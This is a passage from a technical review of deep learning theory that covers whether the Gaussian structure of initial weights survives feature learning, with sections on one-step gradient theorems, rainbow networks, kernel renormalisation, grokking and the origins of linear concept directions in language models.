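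The maximal-update scaling comes from Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), which also contains the word2vec comparison that St-Arnaud and colleagues disputed. Yang and Hu considered every scaling in which a multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the initial weights, and the learning rate vary as fixed powers of the width. They excluded scalings that make the activations or outputs grow without bound and those under which the network's function never changes. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit, every remaining scaling either changes the last hidden representation by an amount of order 1 per unit or makes the output follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers tanh and a smooth approximation to ReLU, for training times that do not grow with the width.

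The maximal update scaling lets every layer change as much as it can without diverging. Compared with the NTK scaling, the initial output weights are smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the network's width, and the hidden layers' learning rate is larger by a factor of n. The untrained network's output therefore approaches zero as n grows. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' finding that the scale of the output determines whether training is lazy.

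A real network may not behave like either limit. Under the standard scaling, the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n as width n grows to keep training stable, and the limit is then a fixed kernel. But Yang and Hu stress that finite-width networks can still learn features with this scaling. Their feature-learning limit beat the NTK limit at classifying handwritten characters from a few examples each, as it did on word2vec. On both tasks, finite networks approached the feature-learning limit's performance as they got wider.

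### The worked example with a different scale

For a network with one hidden layer, maximal update is equivalent to the mean-field limit, in which the output is an average over the units. The earlier worked example shows the difference if 1/m replaces 1/√m:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

As before, each aⱼ is +1 or −1, the pre-activations start standard normal, and the output is too low by 1. The learning rate is now m, to compensate for the smaller gradients. One gradient step then moves the pre-activation of every active unit up or down by 1, whatever the width. With the 1/√m scaling and 10,000 units, it moved by 0.01.

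The linear approximation predicts that the output will rise by 0.5, but it actually rises by about 0.41 because units that fall below zero stop contributing. This gap does not shrink as the network widens.

The distribution of pre-activations also loses its bell shape. Before the step, 34% of the units have a pre-activation between 0 and 1 on this input. The step moves all of them out of that interval, half upwards and half downwards, and only some of the units that started between 1 and 2 replace them, so the share falls to 7%.

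### What happens to the Gaussian distribution in deep networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived the corresponding result for infinitely wide networks of any depth. A constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, with γ₀ = 0 for the NTK limit and γ₀ = 1 for maximal update. After training for a time t, a unit's pre-activation on a given input is

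h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ · (feedback accumulated up to time t)

Here u is a Gaussian process whose covariance is the conjugate kernel of the layer below. The feedback term adds up the training errors, weighted by the similarity between examples and by the gradients that reach the unit. It also depends on the slope of the nonlinearity at h, which for ReLU means whether the unit is active. The feedback is therefore a nonlinear function of Gaussian quantities, so h is generally not Gaussian and becomes Gaussian only as γ₀ approaches zero.

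Deep linear networks are an exception. Their activation function has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the pre-activations stay Gaussian and training changes only their covariance. With one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal length, the kernel grows only along the vector of labels. If that vector has length y, the kernel's value along it rises from 1 to √(1 + γ₀²y²). In other theories, the pre-activations of nonlinear networks also stay Gaussian, and training changes only their covariance.

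Bordelon and Pehlevan tested their equations on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The distributions of pre-activations matched the prediction at the start and end of training. The derivation uses heuristic methods from physics, and it holds the number of examples and the training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. The test also used far fewer examples than the data sets that produce the concept directions in question.

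One part of the initial structure survives in this feature-learning limit. Both this theory and Yang and Hu's imply that a layer's units remain roughly independent draws from a common distribution throughout training, although that distribution changes shape.

These results describe how pre-activations vary across units, or over draws of the weights, for a fixed input, but the preservation hypothesis is about variation over inputs. A first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so if the inputs are Gaussian, it stays Gaussian over inputs no matter how far the weights move. This holds even in the mean-field example, but there every active unit has gained or lost a component along the same training example, so the units have become correlated. The next layer's pre-activations are close to Gaussian because they sum many nearly uncorrelated terms. If those terms share a strong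 common component, the sum can take on the shape of that component's distribution.

### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues worked out how large a gradient step must be before such correlations matter. They took one step on the first layer of a two-layer network and then fit a ridge-regression readout on fresh data. The inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width N all grow in proportion. The dominant direction of the step is the average of the training inputs weighted by their labels, which is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target.

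With a learning rate of constant order, the change in the weights is comparable to the initial weights in spectral norm but much smaller in Frobenius norm. The bulk of the singular values stays in place, and one singular value separates from it if the step exceeds a threshold. For odd activation functions, Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps. The features are better than random ones, but a readout from them cannot beat the best linear model on the raw input. In a simulation with 50 small steps, the errors matched the Gaussian prediction, though they could diverge from it with longer training. The benefit of the first step disappears as the width becomes much larger than the input dimension.

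With a learning rate of order √N, the change is comparable to the initial weights in Frobenius norm too. Each activation changes by roughly its own size, and the weight vectors of different units, which were almost perpendicular at the start, now share a component. Gaussian equivalence then fails, and for some targets the readout's test error falls below the linear limit. For example, if both the network and the target use the error function (erf), the test error vanishes as the number of examples per input dimension grows. If both use tanh, the test error falls below the linear limit. The proof covers only certain pairs of target and activation function, and in general learning a good representation probably takes more than one gradient step.

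The spectral norm of an update sets the largest effect it can have, but its actual effect on new inputs depends on how much they have in common with the training examples. This explains the apparent conflict between the result for small steps and the spectral condition, which implies that an update comparable in spectral norm to the initial weights should be enough to change the representations. Yang and colleagues analyze how the update affects the examples that produced it. Ba and colleagues use fresh Gaussian inputs, and only about 1/√d of such an input's length lies along the learned direction, so each unit's pre-activation shifts by only about 1/√N, as in the lazy regime.

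Real inputs usually share more structure than independent Gaussian vectors do. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) examines inputs drawn from Gaussian clusters and finds that the combined scaling of the learning rate and the spread of the data matters more than either one alone. A learning rate that preserves Gaussian equivalence on unstructured inputs could therefore break it on structured ones.

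### Between the small step and the large one

In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied learning rates η between the two extremes, growing as n^α with α between 0 and 1/2. After the step, the pre-activation of unit j contains an extra term proportional to η aⱼ (β · x), where β is the learned direction and aⱼ is the unit's output weight, of order 1/√N. Expanding the activation function in powers of this term gives components proportional to β · x, (β · x)² and so on. Each higher power carries another factor of η/√N, so it needs a larger learning rate to be visible.

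The degree-k component separates from the bulk as a spike once α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k). This threshold is 0 for the linear component, 1/4 for the quadratic and 1/3 for the cubic. The network learns no nonlinear function when α is below 1/4, but it can learn the quadratic part of the target when α is between 1/4 and 1/3.

Moniri and colleagues also prove that replacing the trained features with the untrained features plus these few spikes does not change the training or test error. Gaussian equivalence fails for the trained features as a whole but still applies to the untrained part. In this setting, the initial structure survives, and the nonlinear knowledge lies in a few added directions. This is the best theoretical support for a weakened preservation hypothesis, but it does not support the inheritance claim, because the useful directions come from the gradient. The theorem covers one gradient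 step, with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a single direction.

Other work varies the size, alignment and depth of the spike. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) treats the spike's strength as adjustable. At zero strength the theory reduces to ordinary Gaussian equivalence, and better alignment between the spike and the target brings the error below the linear limit. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes the same kind of step as a target-dependent shift in the distribution of the hidden weights. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that one step adds a rank-one spike to every layer's kernel, with larger spikes in later layers.

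According to *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023), even one giant step cannot make the hidden units specialise fully in the higher-order parts of a target while its lower-order parts are still present in the training signal. Removing the lower-order parts beforehand allows the units to specialise.

### What a network remembers of its initial weights

In the one-step theorems, most of the initial structure survives because training has barely begun. With more training, the units can reorganise completely. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how, in the mean-field limit, they move substantially and line up with the directions on which the target depends. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved that something similar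 happens in a network of finite width and worked out what remains of its initialization.

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers on one example at a time. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function proportional to θ · x, where θ is a unit vector. Two units can represent the target exactly, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, but only if one points along θ and the other along −θ. With four or more units, there are infinitely many other exact solutions, because a pair of units pointing in opposite directions can produce a linear function along any line, and several such pairs can add up to the target. The loss and all gradients are zero at each of these solutions, so the loss does not distinguish between them.

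SGD nevertheless turns every unit towards θ or −θ if the initial weights are small enough. At first the network's output is close to zero, so the error almost equals the target. The gradient, averaged over Gaussian inputs, pulls each unit's weight vector along θ if its output weight is positive and along −θ if it is negative. The strength of this pull does not depend on the vector's direction. The component along this line grows exponentially, while the perpendicular component stays near its tiny initial size. The units therefore line up before the network has learned much, and their weights then grow until the output fits the target.

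What depends on the initial weights is how much each unit contributes to the output. For a unit with output weight a and weight vector w, let

G = (|a| + the component of w along the unit's final direction) / 2

at initialisation. Among the units that end up pointing the same way, each one's share of the output is nearly proportional to G². Suppose two units both start with |a| = 1 and a weight vector of length 1, in units of the small initial scale. One starts 60 degrees from its final direction and the other 120 degrees. Their values of G are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first ends up contributing nine times as much as the second, although both point in the same direction.

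Tsikouras and colleagues checked this prediction with 20-dimensional inputs, in 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at every width. In a separate run with 1,000 units and two-dimensional inputs, every unit was within 0.05 radians of its final direction by step 3,540, but the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440. The theorem requires a linear target, Gaussian inputs and very small initial weights. Whether the result extends to larger initial weights and richer targets is an open question. The weights also grow to many times their starting size, so training does not end near initialisation.

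A trained network can depend on its initial weights in predictable detail even after the weights have lost their initial distribution. In this experiment, the units start out pointing in many directions and end up along a single line, yet anyone who knows θ and the initial weights can predict how much each unit will contribute. Initialisation memory is therefore not evidence that the Gaussian structure has survived. If a further layer took these units' outputs as input, each of its pre-activations would be one multiple of θ · x when θ · x is positive and, in general, a different multiple when it is negative. Such a pre-activation is not Gaussian over Gaussian inputs, however wide the network is.

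## The case that the Gaussian form survives and the covariance is learned

A layer's weights can move far from their initial values and still have a Gaussian distribution. At initialisation, the weight vectors of a layer's units are independent draws from a Gaussian whose covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, so their variance is the same in every direction of the layer's input. Training could replace this covariance with a learned one that has more variance along useful directions, while the distribution stays Gaussian.

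### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is the input's label, which is +1 or −1, and the second is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. A layer of many linear units has weight vectors with mean zero and covariance C. Averaged over units, the product of the pre-activations on two inputs x and x′ is xᵀCx′, which measures how similar the two inputs look to the next layer. For the input (1, 3), the similarities are:

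| Similarity of (1, 3) to | Before training, variances 1 and 1 | After training, variances 9 and 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −3), same label | −8 | 8 |
| (−1, 3), opposite label | 8 | −8 |
| itself | 10 | 10 |

Kernel regression trained on the single example (1, 3) with label +1 predicts −0.8 for (1, −3) and 0.8 for (−1, 3) when it uses the untrained layer. Both predictions are wrong, and using the trained layer reverses them. Yet for each of these inputs, the histogram of pre-activations across units is the same Gaussian before and after training, with mean 0 and variance 10.

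The histogram over inputs does change. For example, suppose training changes a unit's weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3). Before training, its pre-activation is the label plus noise of standard deviation 3, which has one peak and a kurtosis of 2.98. Afterwards, it is three times the label plus noise of standard deviation 1, which has peaks at 3 and −3 and a kurtosis of 1.38. A change of covariance can therefore leave a layer Gaussian across units but make it clearly non-Gaussian over inputs, and the preservation hypothesis requires it to be Gaussian over inputs. Most of the evidence for a surviving Gaussian form concerns variation across units or training runs.

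### Rainbow networks

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, extended this idea to whole trained networks. The difficulty is that the layers depend on one another. Two networks that start from different random weights can represent the same information along different directions, so a covariance estimated in one network's coordinates is meaningless in the other's. Their model deals with this as follows:

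1. Alignment. Run the same images through both networks, and find the rotation that brings one network's activation vectors as close as possible to the other's. A good rotation exists if the two conjugate kernels agree, because inner products determine a set of vectors up to rotation.
2. Gaussian weights. Assume that, given the earlier layers, each unit's weight vector is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and a learned covariance C. The weight matrix is then G·C^(1/2), where the entries of G are independent standard normal numbers and C is rotated into the network's own coordinates.
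3. Resampling. Estimate each layer's covariance from a trained network. Draw a new first layer, run the training images through it, and compute the rotation that aligns its activations with the original ones. Use this rotation to adjust the second layer's covariance, draw the second layer, and continue upwards.

An untrained network is the special case in which every weight covariance C is the identity. Guth and colleagues proved that networks sampled from the same model converge to the same function as their layers widen, although their weights differ. The theorem also covers non-Gaussian weight distributions, so agreement between wide trained networks up to a rotation does not show that their weights are Gaussian.

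The learned covariances were approximately low-rank. In a network with three hidden layers, keeping only about 30 directions in a layer of width 128 did not reduce accuracy. Each layer thus selects a few dozen directions in its input and then expands them again with random nonlinear units. Much of this selection requires no labels, since the principal components of the incoming activations worked almost as well as the learned directions, especially in the earlier layers.

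### Resampled against trained networks

The main test used a scattering network, a convolutional network with fixed spatial filters (wavelets) that learns only how to combine channels. It had seven hidden layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. At the largest width, the test accuracies were:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with SGD | 92% |
| Resampled, original classifier rotated to fit | 85% |
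| Resampled, classifier retrained | 89% |

The resampled hidden layers share only their covariances with the trained ones, so the covariances must hold most of what these layers learned. It is less clear how much of the accuracy requires learning in the hidden layers. Guth and colleagues note that most methods based on fixed convolutional kernels are less than 83% accurate, but they cite an untrained kernel, from an infinitely wide convolutional network, that reaches 90%.

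The Gaussian model became less accurate as the networks got narrower. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was inadequate at the widths used in practice. The model also depends on the fixed wavelets, because ordinary convolutional networks learn spatial filters tuned to particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian cannot generate. Even on CIFAR-10, after Guth and colleagues divided out the learned covariance, 2%, 4% and 8% of the eigenvalues in layers 2, 4 and 6 still fell outside the range expected of random entries. They conclude that the Gaussian model probably holds only when a network is wide relative to the complexity of its task.

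The alignment step held up better on harder data. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the activations of most layers converged after rotation as width increased, but in the last few layers the remaining error was about as large as the activations.

### How gradient descent changes the covariance

Guth and colleagues also followed the scattering network's weights during SGD. For each principal direction of a layer's final covariance, they collected the components of the units' weight vectors along that direction into one vector, with one entry per unit. In the fourth layer, which has 512 units, training lengthened these vectors, starting with the leading directions, but barely rotated them. Each unit's component along a given direction therefore grew by roughly the same factor. The trained matrix was approximately W₀·C^(1/2), where W₀ is the initial matrix and C is the learned covariance,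 so dividing out C^(1/2) almost recovers the initial weights.

This is strong initialisation memory in a network that has learned features. It supports part of the preservation hypothesis, because the Gaussian randomness in the trained weights is left over from initialisation. But training determined the leading directions and moved the weights a long way along them. The particular random draw also matters little, since a fresh draw with the same covariances performs almost as well.

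A single gradient step can change the covariance of the weights while keeping them Gaussian. As in the one-step theorems, the step shifts each unit's initial weight vector w along one shared direction s, in proportion to the unit's output weight a. If a is Gaussian and independent of w, the updated weight vector is also Gaussian, with extra variance along s. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* proves that a kernel with Gaussian weights and a target-dependent matrix approximates the network's new kernel, even for learning rates proportional to the input dimension.

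Whether the distribution stays Gaussian depends on how the output weights are initialized. Suppose w has variance 1 along s, and the step moves each unit by 3a along s, where a is the unit's output weight. If the output weights are standard normal, the new distribution along s is a Gaussian with variance 10. If every output weight is +1 or −1, the covariance is the same, but the distribution is not Gaussian because half of the units cluster around 3 and the other half around −3.

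### Theories in which the kernel is rescaled

The rainbow model takes its covariances from a trained network, whereas several theories from statistical physics derive them. Most of these theories assume a special form of training. Each gradient step includes weight decay and added random noise, and training continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. For squared error, the probability of a weight vector θ at this equilibrium is proportional to

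exp(−|θ|²/(2σ²) − (sum of squared errors)/(2T))

where T is the noise level and σ² is the variance that the weights would have without data. This is also the Bayesian posterior for a network with a Gaussian prior on its weights.

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this problem exactly for networks without nonlinearities, in the limit where the width N and the number of examples P grow at a fixed ratio α = P/N. They average over the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output. Each time, the effect of the removed layer on the rest of the network reduces to a single number u that multiplies the kernel. With one hidden layer, σ = 1, α below 1 and vanishing noise, u satisfies

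1 − u = α(1 − r/u)

where r measures how large the readout weights must be to fit the labels directly from the input. When the width is much larger than the number of examples, α is close to 0 and u is 1, as in the infinite-width theory. If α = 0.5 and r = 4, then u is about 1.69. Labels that are hard to fit therefore enlarge the kernel by 69%, equally in all directions.

Rescaling a kernel has a limited effect on predictions. In kernel regression without a noise term, the common factor cancels out of the average prediction and changes only the spread between sampled networks. With noise, it also changes how strongly the regression is regularised. Rescaling still works well as a correction in some settings. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), it matches the errors of fully connected networks trained with noisy gradients on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, although convolutional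 networks need a kernel that varies with position in the image. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the approach to networks with ten hidden layers and finds that rescaling without any preferred direction accounts for most of the gap between finite networks and the infinite-width limit, especially at moderate depth and with moderate amounts of data per unit.

Li and Sompolinsky warn that a scalar factor does not capture all the statistics of the hidden kernels, even in linear networks. Correctly predicting the test error does not show that the representations kept their initial shape.

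### Theories in which the kernel changes shape

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, derived equations for the change in shape. In their theory, pre-activations remain nearly Gaussian across units and training runs, while their covariance adapts to the data. Let δ be the vector of remaining training errors divided by the noise variance. In the simplest case, the main correction subtracts a multiple of δδᵀ/N from the inverse of the covariance. Subtracting from the inverse increases the covariance itself, so the pre-activations vary more along δ, the direction in which the network still has to change its outputs. The size of the effect is

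χ = δᵀQδ/N

where Q is the kernel that the layer below supplies. Because this expression sums over all pairs of training examples, χ can be of order 1 even in a wide network. Fully connected networks reach this point at large width only with the mean-field scaling.

They tested the theory by training a three-layer convolutional network with 100 channels to imitate a random teacher network. The first-layer weights had a variance of 0.254 along the teacher's weight vector, compared with an average of 0.039 along random directions. The hidden layer's pre-activations had corresponding variances of 64.4 and 2.3. The histograms were almost perfectly Gaussian in both layers, which suggests that strong feature learning need not disturb the Gaussian form.

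The Gaussian fit was less complete on photographs. Seroussi and colleagues trained Myrtle-5, a small convolutional network with ReLU units and 256 channels, on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Most directions still looked Gaussian, but in the first two layers the direction of greatest variance did not. The next two layers were closer to Gaussian.

The simplest case shows why theories with a rescaled kernel and theories with a reshaped one can both predict the same networks well. Suppose the target is an eigenvector of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ, and the noise variance is κ. The average prediction is then the target multiplied by λ/(λ + κ). If λ = κ, this factor is one half. Doubling λ raises it to two thirds, whether or not the other eigenvalues also double, so we cannot tell from the average output whether the kernel changed shape.

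Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Kernels to Features* that this equivalence extends across scalings for the average output of linear networks. The covariance of the outputs still differs, since in the mean-field scaling it stretches along directions relevant to the task, which rescaling theories miss. In nonlinear networks even the averages differ, and only the adaptive theory correctly predicts that the number of examples needed grows more slowly than for the infinite-width kernel. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) shows that in Bayesian networks, the most probable kernel after training differs from the initial infinite-width kernel whenever the training labels are not all zero.

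### From one Gaussian to a mixture

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) connects it with the point where a single Gaussian no longer describes the hidden units.

Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns from Gaussian inputs. The target depends on the input x only through its projection w* · x onto a fixed unit vector w*, and consists of a linear term and a smaller cubic term. Physicists describe the state of such a system with an order parameter, a quantity whose value distinguishes one phase from another. Here it is

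Φ = w · w*

the overlap between a unit's weight vector w and the target direction. A unit with Φ near 0 has no particular preference for the target direction, and one with Φ near 1 or −1 has specialised in it.

Weight decay pulls Φ towards 0, while the remaining training error favours units that align with the target. The balance depends on

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, d the input dimension, N the width, σ² the noise level, and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. (This u is unrelated to Li and Sompolinsky's factor.) More data, less noise or fewer units all increase it. Below a critical value, about 30.2 in their example, Φ has a single Gaussian peak at 0, which widens as the network learns. At the critical value, peaks near 1 and −1 become as favourable as the one at 0. The distribution turns into a mixture of Gaussians, in which some units have specialised and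 the rest have not. With still more data, the peak at 0 disappears.

The transition is called first-order because the new peaks appear away from the old one instead of growing out of it. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised units to droplets forming in a vapour.

They tested this with ensembles of 200 networks, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic term at σ² ≈ 0.18 (u ≈ 30.2). A fixed infinite-width kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn it. The units apparently learn the relevant direction from the easy linear term and then reuse it for the cubic one. For addition modulo a prime number, a standard grokking task, their equations predict the same sequence of phases.

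The connection with delayed generalisation is looser. The theory describes trained networks at equilibrium, so data, noise or width triggers the transition, not training time. Its calculations also replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that is the main sign of grokking. The theory does explain an abrupt change in the representation. It also places a limit on the intermediate position, because a changing covariance can describe gradual feature learning but not units that split into specialised groups. Guth and colleagues likewise suggest using Gaussian mixtures to extend the rainbow model to networks where a single Gaussian fails.

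### Noisy equilibrium and ordinary SGD

The physics theories support preservation less than their Gaussian distributions suggest. At equilibrium, the added noise has erased all dependence on the initial weights. Without any data, weight decay and Gaussian noise would turn almost any starting distribution into a Gaussian, so the Gaussian form in these theories comes from the training procedure. Ordinary SGD adds no such noise and stops long before the weights could lose their dependence on their initial values. If its weights remain Gaussian, there must be a different reason, such as the stretching of the initial weights that Guth and colleagues observed.

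Recent studies of trained networks only partly close this gap. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) fits Gaussian models to weight matrices before and after training. A simple model with independent entries fits at initialisation, but the trained weights require a Gaussian model with additional parameters. In networks that started with Gaussian weights, the departure from the simple model roughly doubled from each layer to the next. These results are consistent with training changing the parameters of a Gaussian while preserving its form, but they concern weights, not activations.

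*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) interprets abrupt changes during the training of small transformers by analogy with the grokking theory. It notes that the theory was derived only for simplified two-layer networks and algorithmic tasks.

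## The case that data and the training objective produce linear structure

In theories of a learned covariance, the weights keep their initial Gaussian form, but the useful directions come from the data. A rival explanation holds that concepts become linear directions because the training data have a certain statistical structure and the loss is lowest when the network reproduces it. If so, almost any initial weights would lead to the same result.

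### A model of next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, developed this explanation for networks that predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Their model treats text as follows:

- A concept is a hidden yes-or-no property, such as "royal" or "female". Concepts may depend on one another.
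- A token corresponds to one complete setting of the concepts, so "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.
- A context is the text so far. It fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

The network assigns a vector f(x) to each context x and a vector g(y) to each token y. It then computes probabilities with the softmax formula, which language models use in their last layer:

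p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′, and training minimises cross-entropy. In this model, a concept is linearly encoded if changing it, while holding the other concepts fixed, always moves the token vector in the same direction.

When we divide the probabilities of two tokens, the sum cancels:

ln(p(y | x) / p(y′ | x)) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y′))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. Suppose the log-odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open. Then the vector differences for the two pairs have the same inner product with each of those context vectors. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the log-odds for a concept's token pairs always equal the concept's overall log-odds, the pairs' vector differences are all parallel within the space spanned by such context vectors.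 Independent concepts meet this condition. If a concept depends directly on n others, a weaker version of the condition confines its differences to at most 2ⁿ dimensions.

### Four words and two attributes

Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the training data contain two contexts with these probabilities:

| Context | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably royal, gender open | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
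| Royalty open, probably female | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The log-odds are additive, which means that each attribute contributes its own amount and no combination gets a bonus. In each row, p(king) · p(woman) therefore equals p(queen) · p(man). Taking logarithms and applying the formula above gives, for both contexts,

f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen) − g(man) + g(woman)) = 0

If the vectors have two coordinates and the two context vectors are not parallel, the expression in brackets must be zero, so g(king) − g(queen) = g(man) − g(woman) and the four words form a parallelogram. For example, if the context vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and "man" is at the origin, then "king" is at (1.39, 0), "woman" at (0, 1.39) and "queen" at (1.39, 1.39), where ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

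Wherever the word vectors start, any training run that reproduces the table ends with them in a parallelogram, although the initial weights may affect its shape and orientation through the context vectors. Different data could rule out a parallelogram. For example, no parallelogram could reproduce the probabilities if a third context gave "king" a probability of 0.4, "queen" 0.1, and "man" and "woman" 0.25 each.

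Initialisation does matter in dimensions that the context vectors don't use. Suppose each vector has a third coordinate, which is zero in both context vectors. The gradient for a word vector is a combination of context vectors, so if those stay fixed, training never changes the word's third coordinate. If that coordinate starts at 0.5 for "king" and "woman" and −0.5 for the other two words, the cosine similarity between the two gender differences is only 0.32 after training. With starting values a tenth as large, it is 0.99. In this example, the initial values that training leaves unchanged obscure the linear structure that the data produce.

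Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none of them. Without these conditions, two models can assign identical probabilities even though a parallelogram in one is distorted in the other, as in the example with a spare dimension. Real models trained from different starting points also produce only approximately the same probabilities.

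### How gradient descent aligns the differences

The log-odds argument does not cover contexts that rule a word out, because the log-odds are then infinite and the vectors grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues therefore isolated the part of training that deals with these cases. For one concept, they take a context that fixes it at "yes", with vector f₁, and another that fixes it at "no", with vector f₀. For each pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, Δ is the "yes" token's vector minus the "no" token's vector. The loss is the sum over all pairs of

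exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

If the context vectors are fixed, every difference Δ is trained on the same classification problem. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on this loss turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Since this direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, all the differences become parallel.

For example, let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1), and suppose two differences start at (3, −2) and (−1, 4). Their cosine similarity is −0.74, so they point in mostly opposite directions. With very small steps, a coordinate that starts at z₀ equals ln(t + e^(z₀)) after training time t. The cosine similarity is 0.90 at t = 10 and above 0.999 at t = 1,000, because both vectors turn towards (1, 1).

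In this example, gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions matters even though training ends far from initialisation. The vectors become exactly parallel only in the limit as their lengths go to infinity.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the token differences align with the difference between the context vectors when both train together. The theorem assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular to one another and equal in length. High-dimensional Gaussian initialisation approximately meets this assumption, but the linear structure is absent at the start because the differences are then perpendicular. The simulations suggest that the assumption about the starting vectors is unnecessary.

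### Assumptions and tests

The proofs simplify language models in several ways:

- All concepts are binary, and every combination of concepts has its own token.
- A context affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes.
- Every context and token has a freely adjustable vector, as if the earlier layers could produce any output.
- The log-odds theorem requires accurate log-odds, and the gradient-descent theorems cover a simplified loss for one concept at a time.

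The theory also applies only to the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments usually find the clearest linear directions in the middle layers, and lists this mismatch as an open problem.

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated three to seven concepts with random dependencies, so the log-odds condition did not generally hold. After training, the token differences for a concept still had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.997 with SGD and 0.91 to 0.996 with Adam. When they used 12 concepts and left out some contexts and combinations of concepts, the average was 0.90 for tokens but only 0.55 for contexts.

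The evidence from a real language model, LLaMA-2, is weaker. Token differences for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were almost perpendicular, though Lee, Canby and colleagues note that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In another test, which used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, the average cosine similarity between context differences and token differences was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. This agrees with the theory in sign, but the effect is very small.

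*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test, predicting a model's geometry from its training data alone. In the theory, differences between token scores match the log-odds of the tokens that occur after a context, while a second component, which grows during training, lowers the scores of tokens that never occur there. The second component eventually dominates, so the representations of contexts followed by the same set of tokens converge to the same direction, even if the token frequencies differ. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories showed the predicted pattern. The data had a vocabulary of only 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, and training continued until the loss was almost as low as possible. Large language models are trained on far more contexts, and their training stops well before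 the loss gets that close to its minimum.

### Evidence that data control the outcome

Linear structure in word vectors can come from statistics that exist before anyone trains a network. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models words as sets of binary attributes that determine how often they occur together. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting co-occurrence matrix already contain parallelograms such as the one formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Taking the logarithm of the matrix strengthens the pattern, as expected if attributes multiply probabilities, because the logarithm turns products into sums. According to the model, an analogy survives the removal of all its own word pairs from the text because the other words still carry information about the attributes.

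Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used derivatives at eight examples to approximate the network's computation from subject to object with a linear map plus a constant. They measured how often an edit based on this map changed the model's answer to the intended one. Across relations, this rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the pretraining data. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

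The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose intermediate versions are public, it did not matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold. A model could complete a relation correctly without encoding it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

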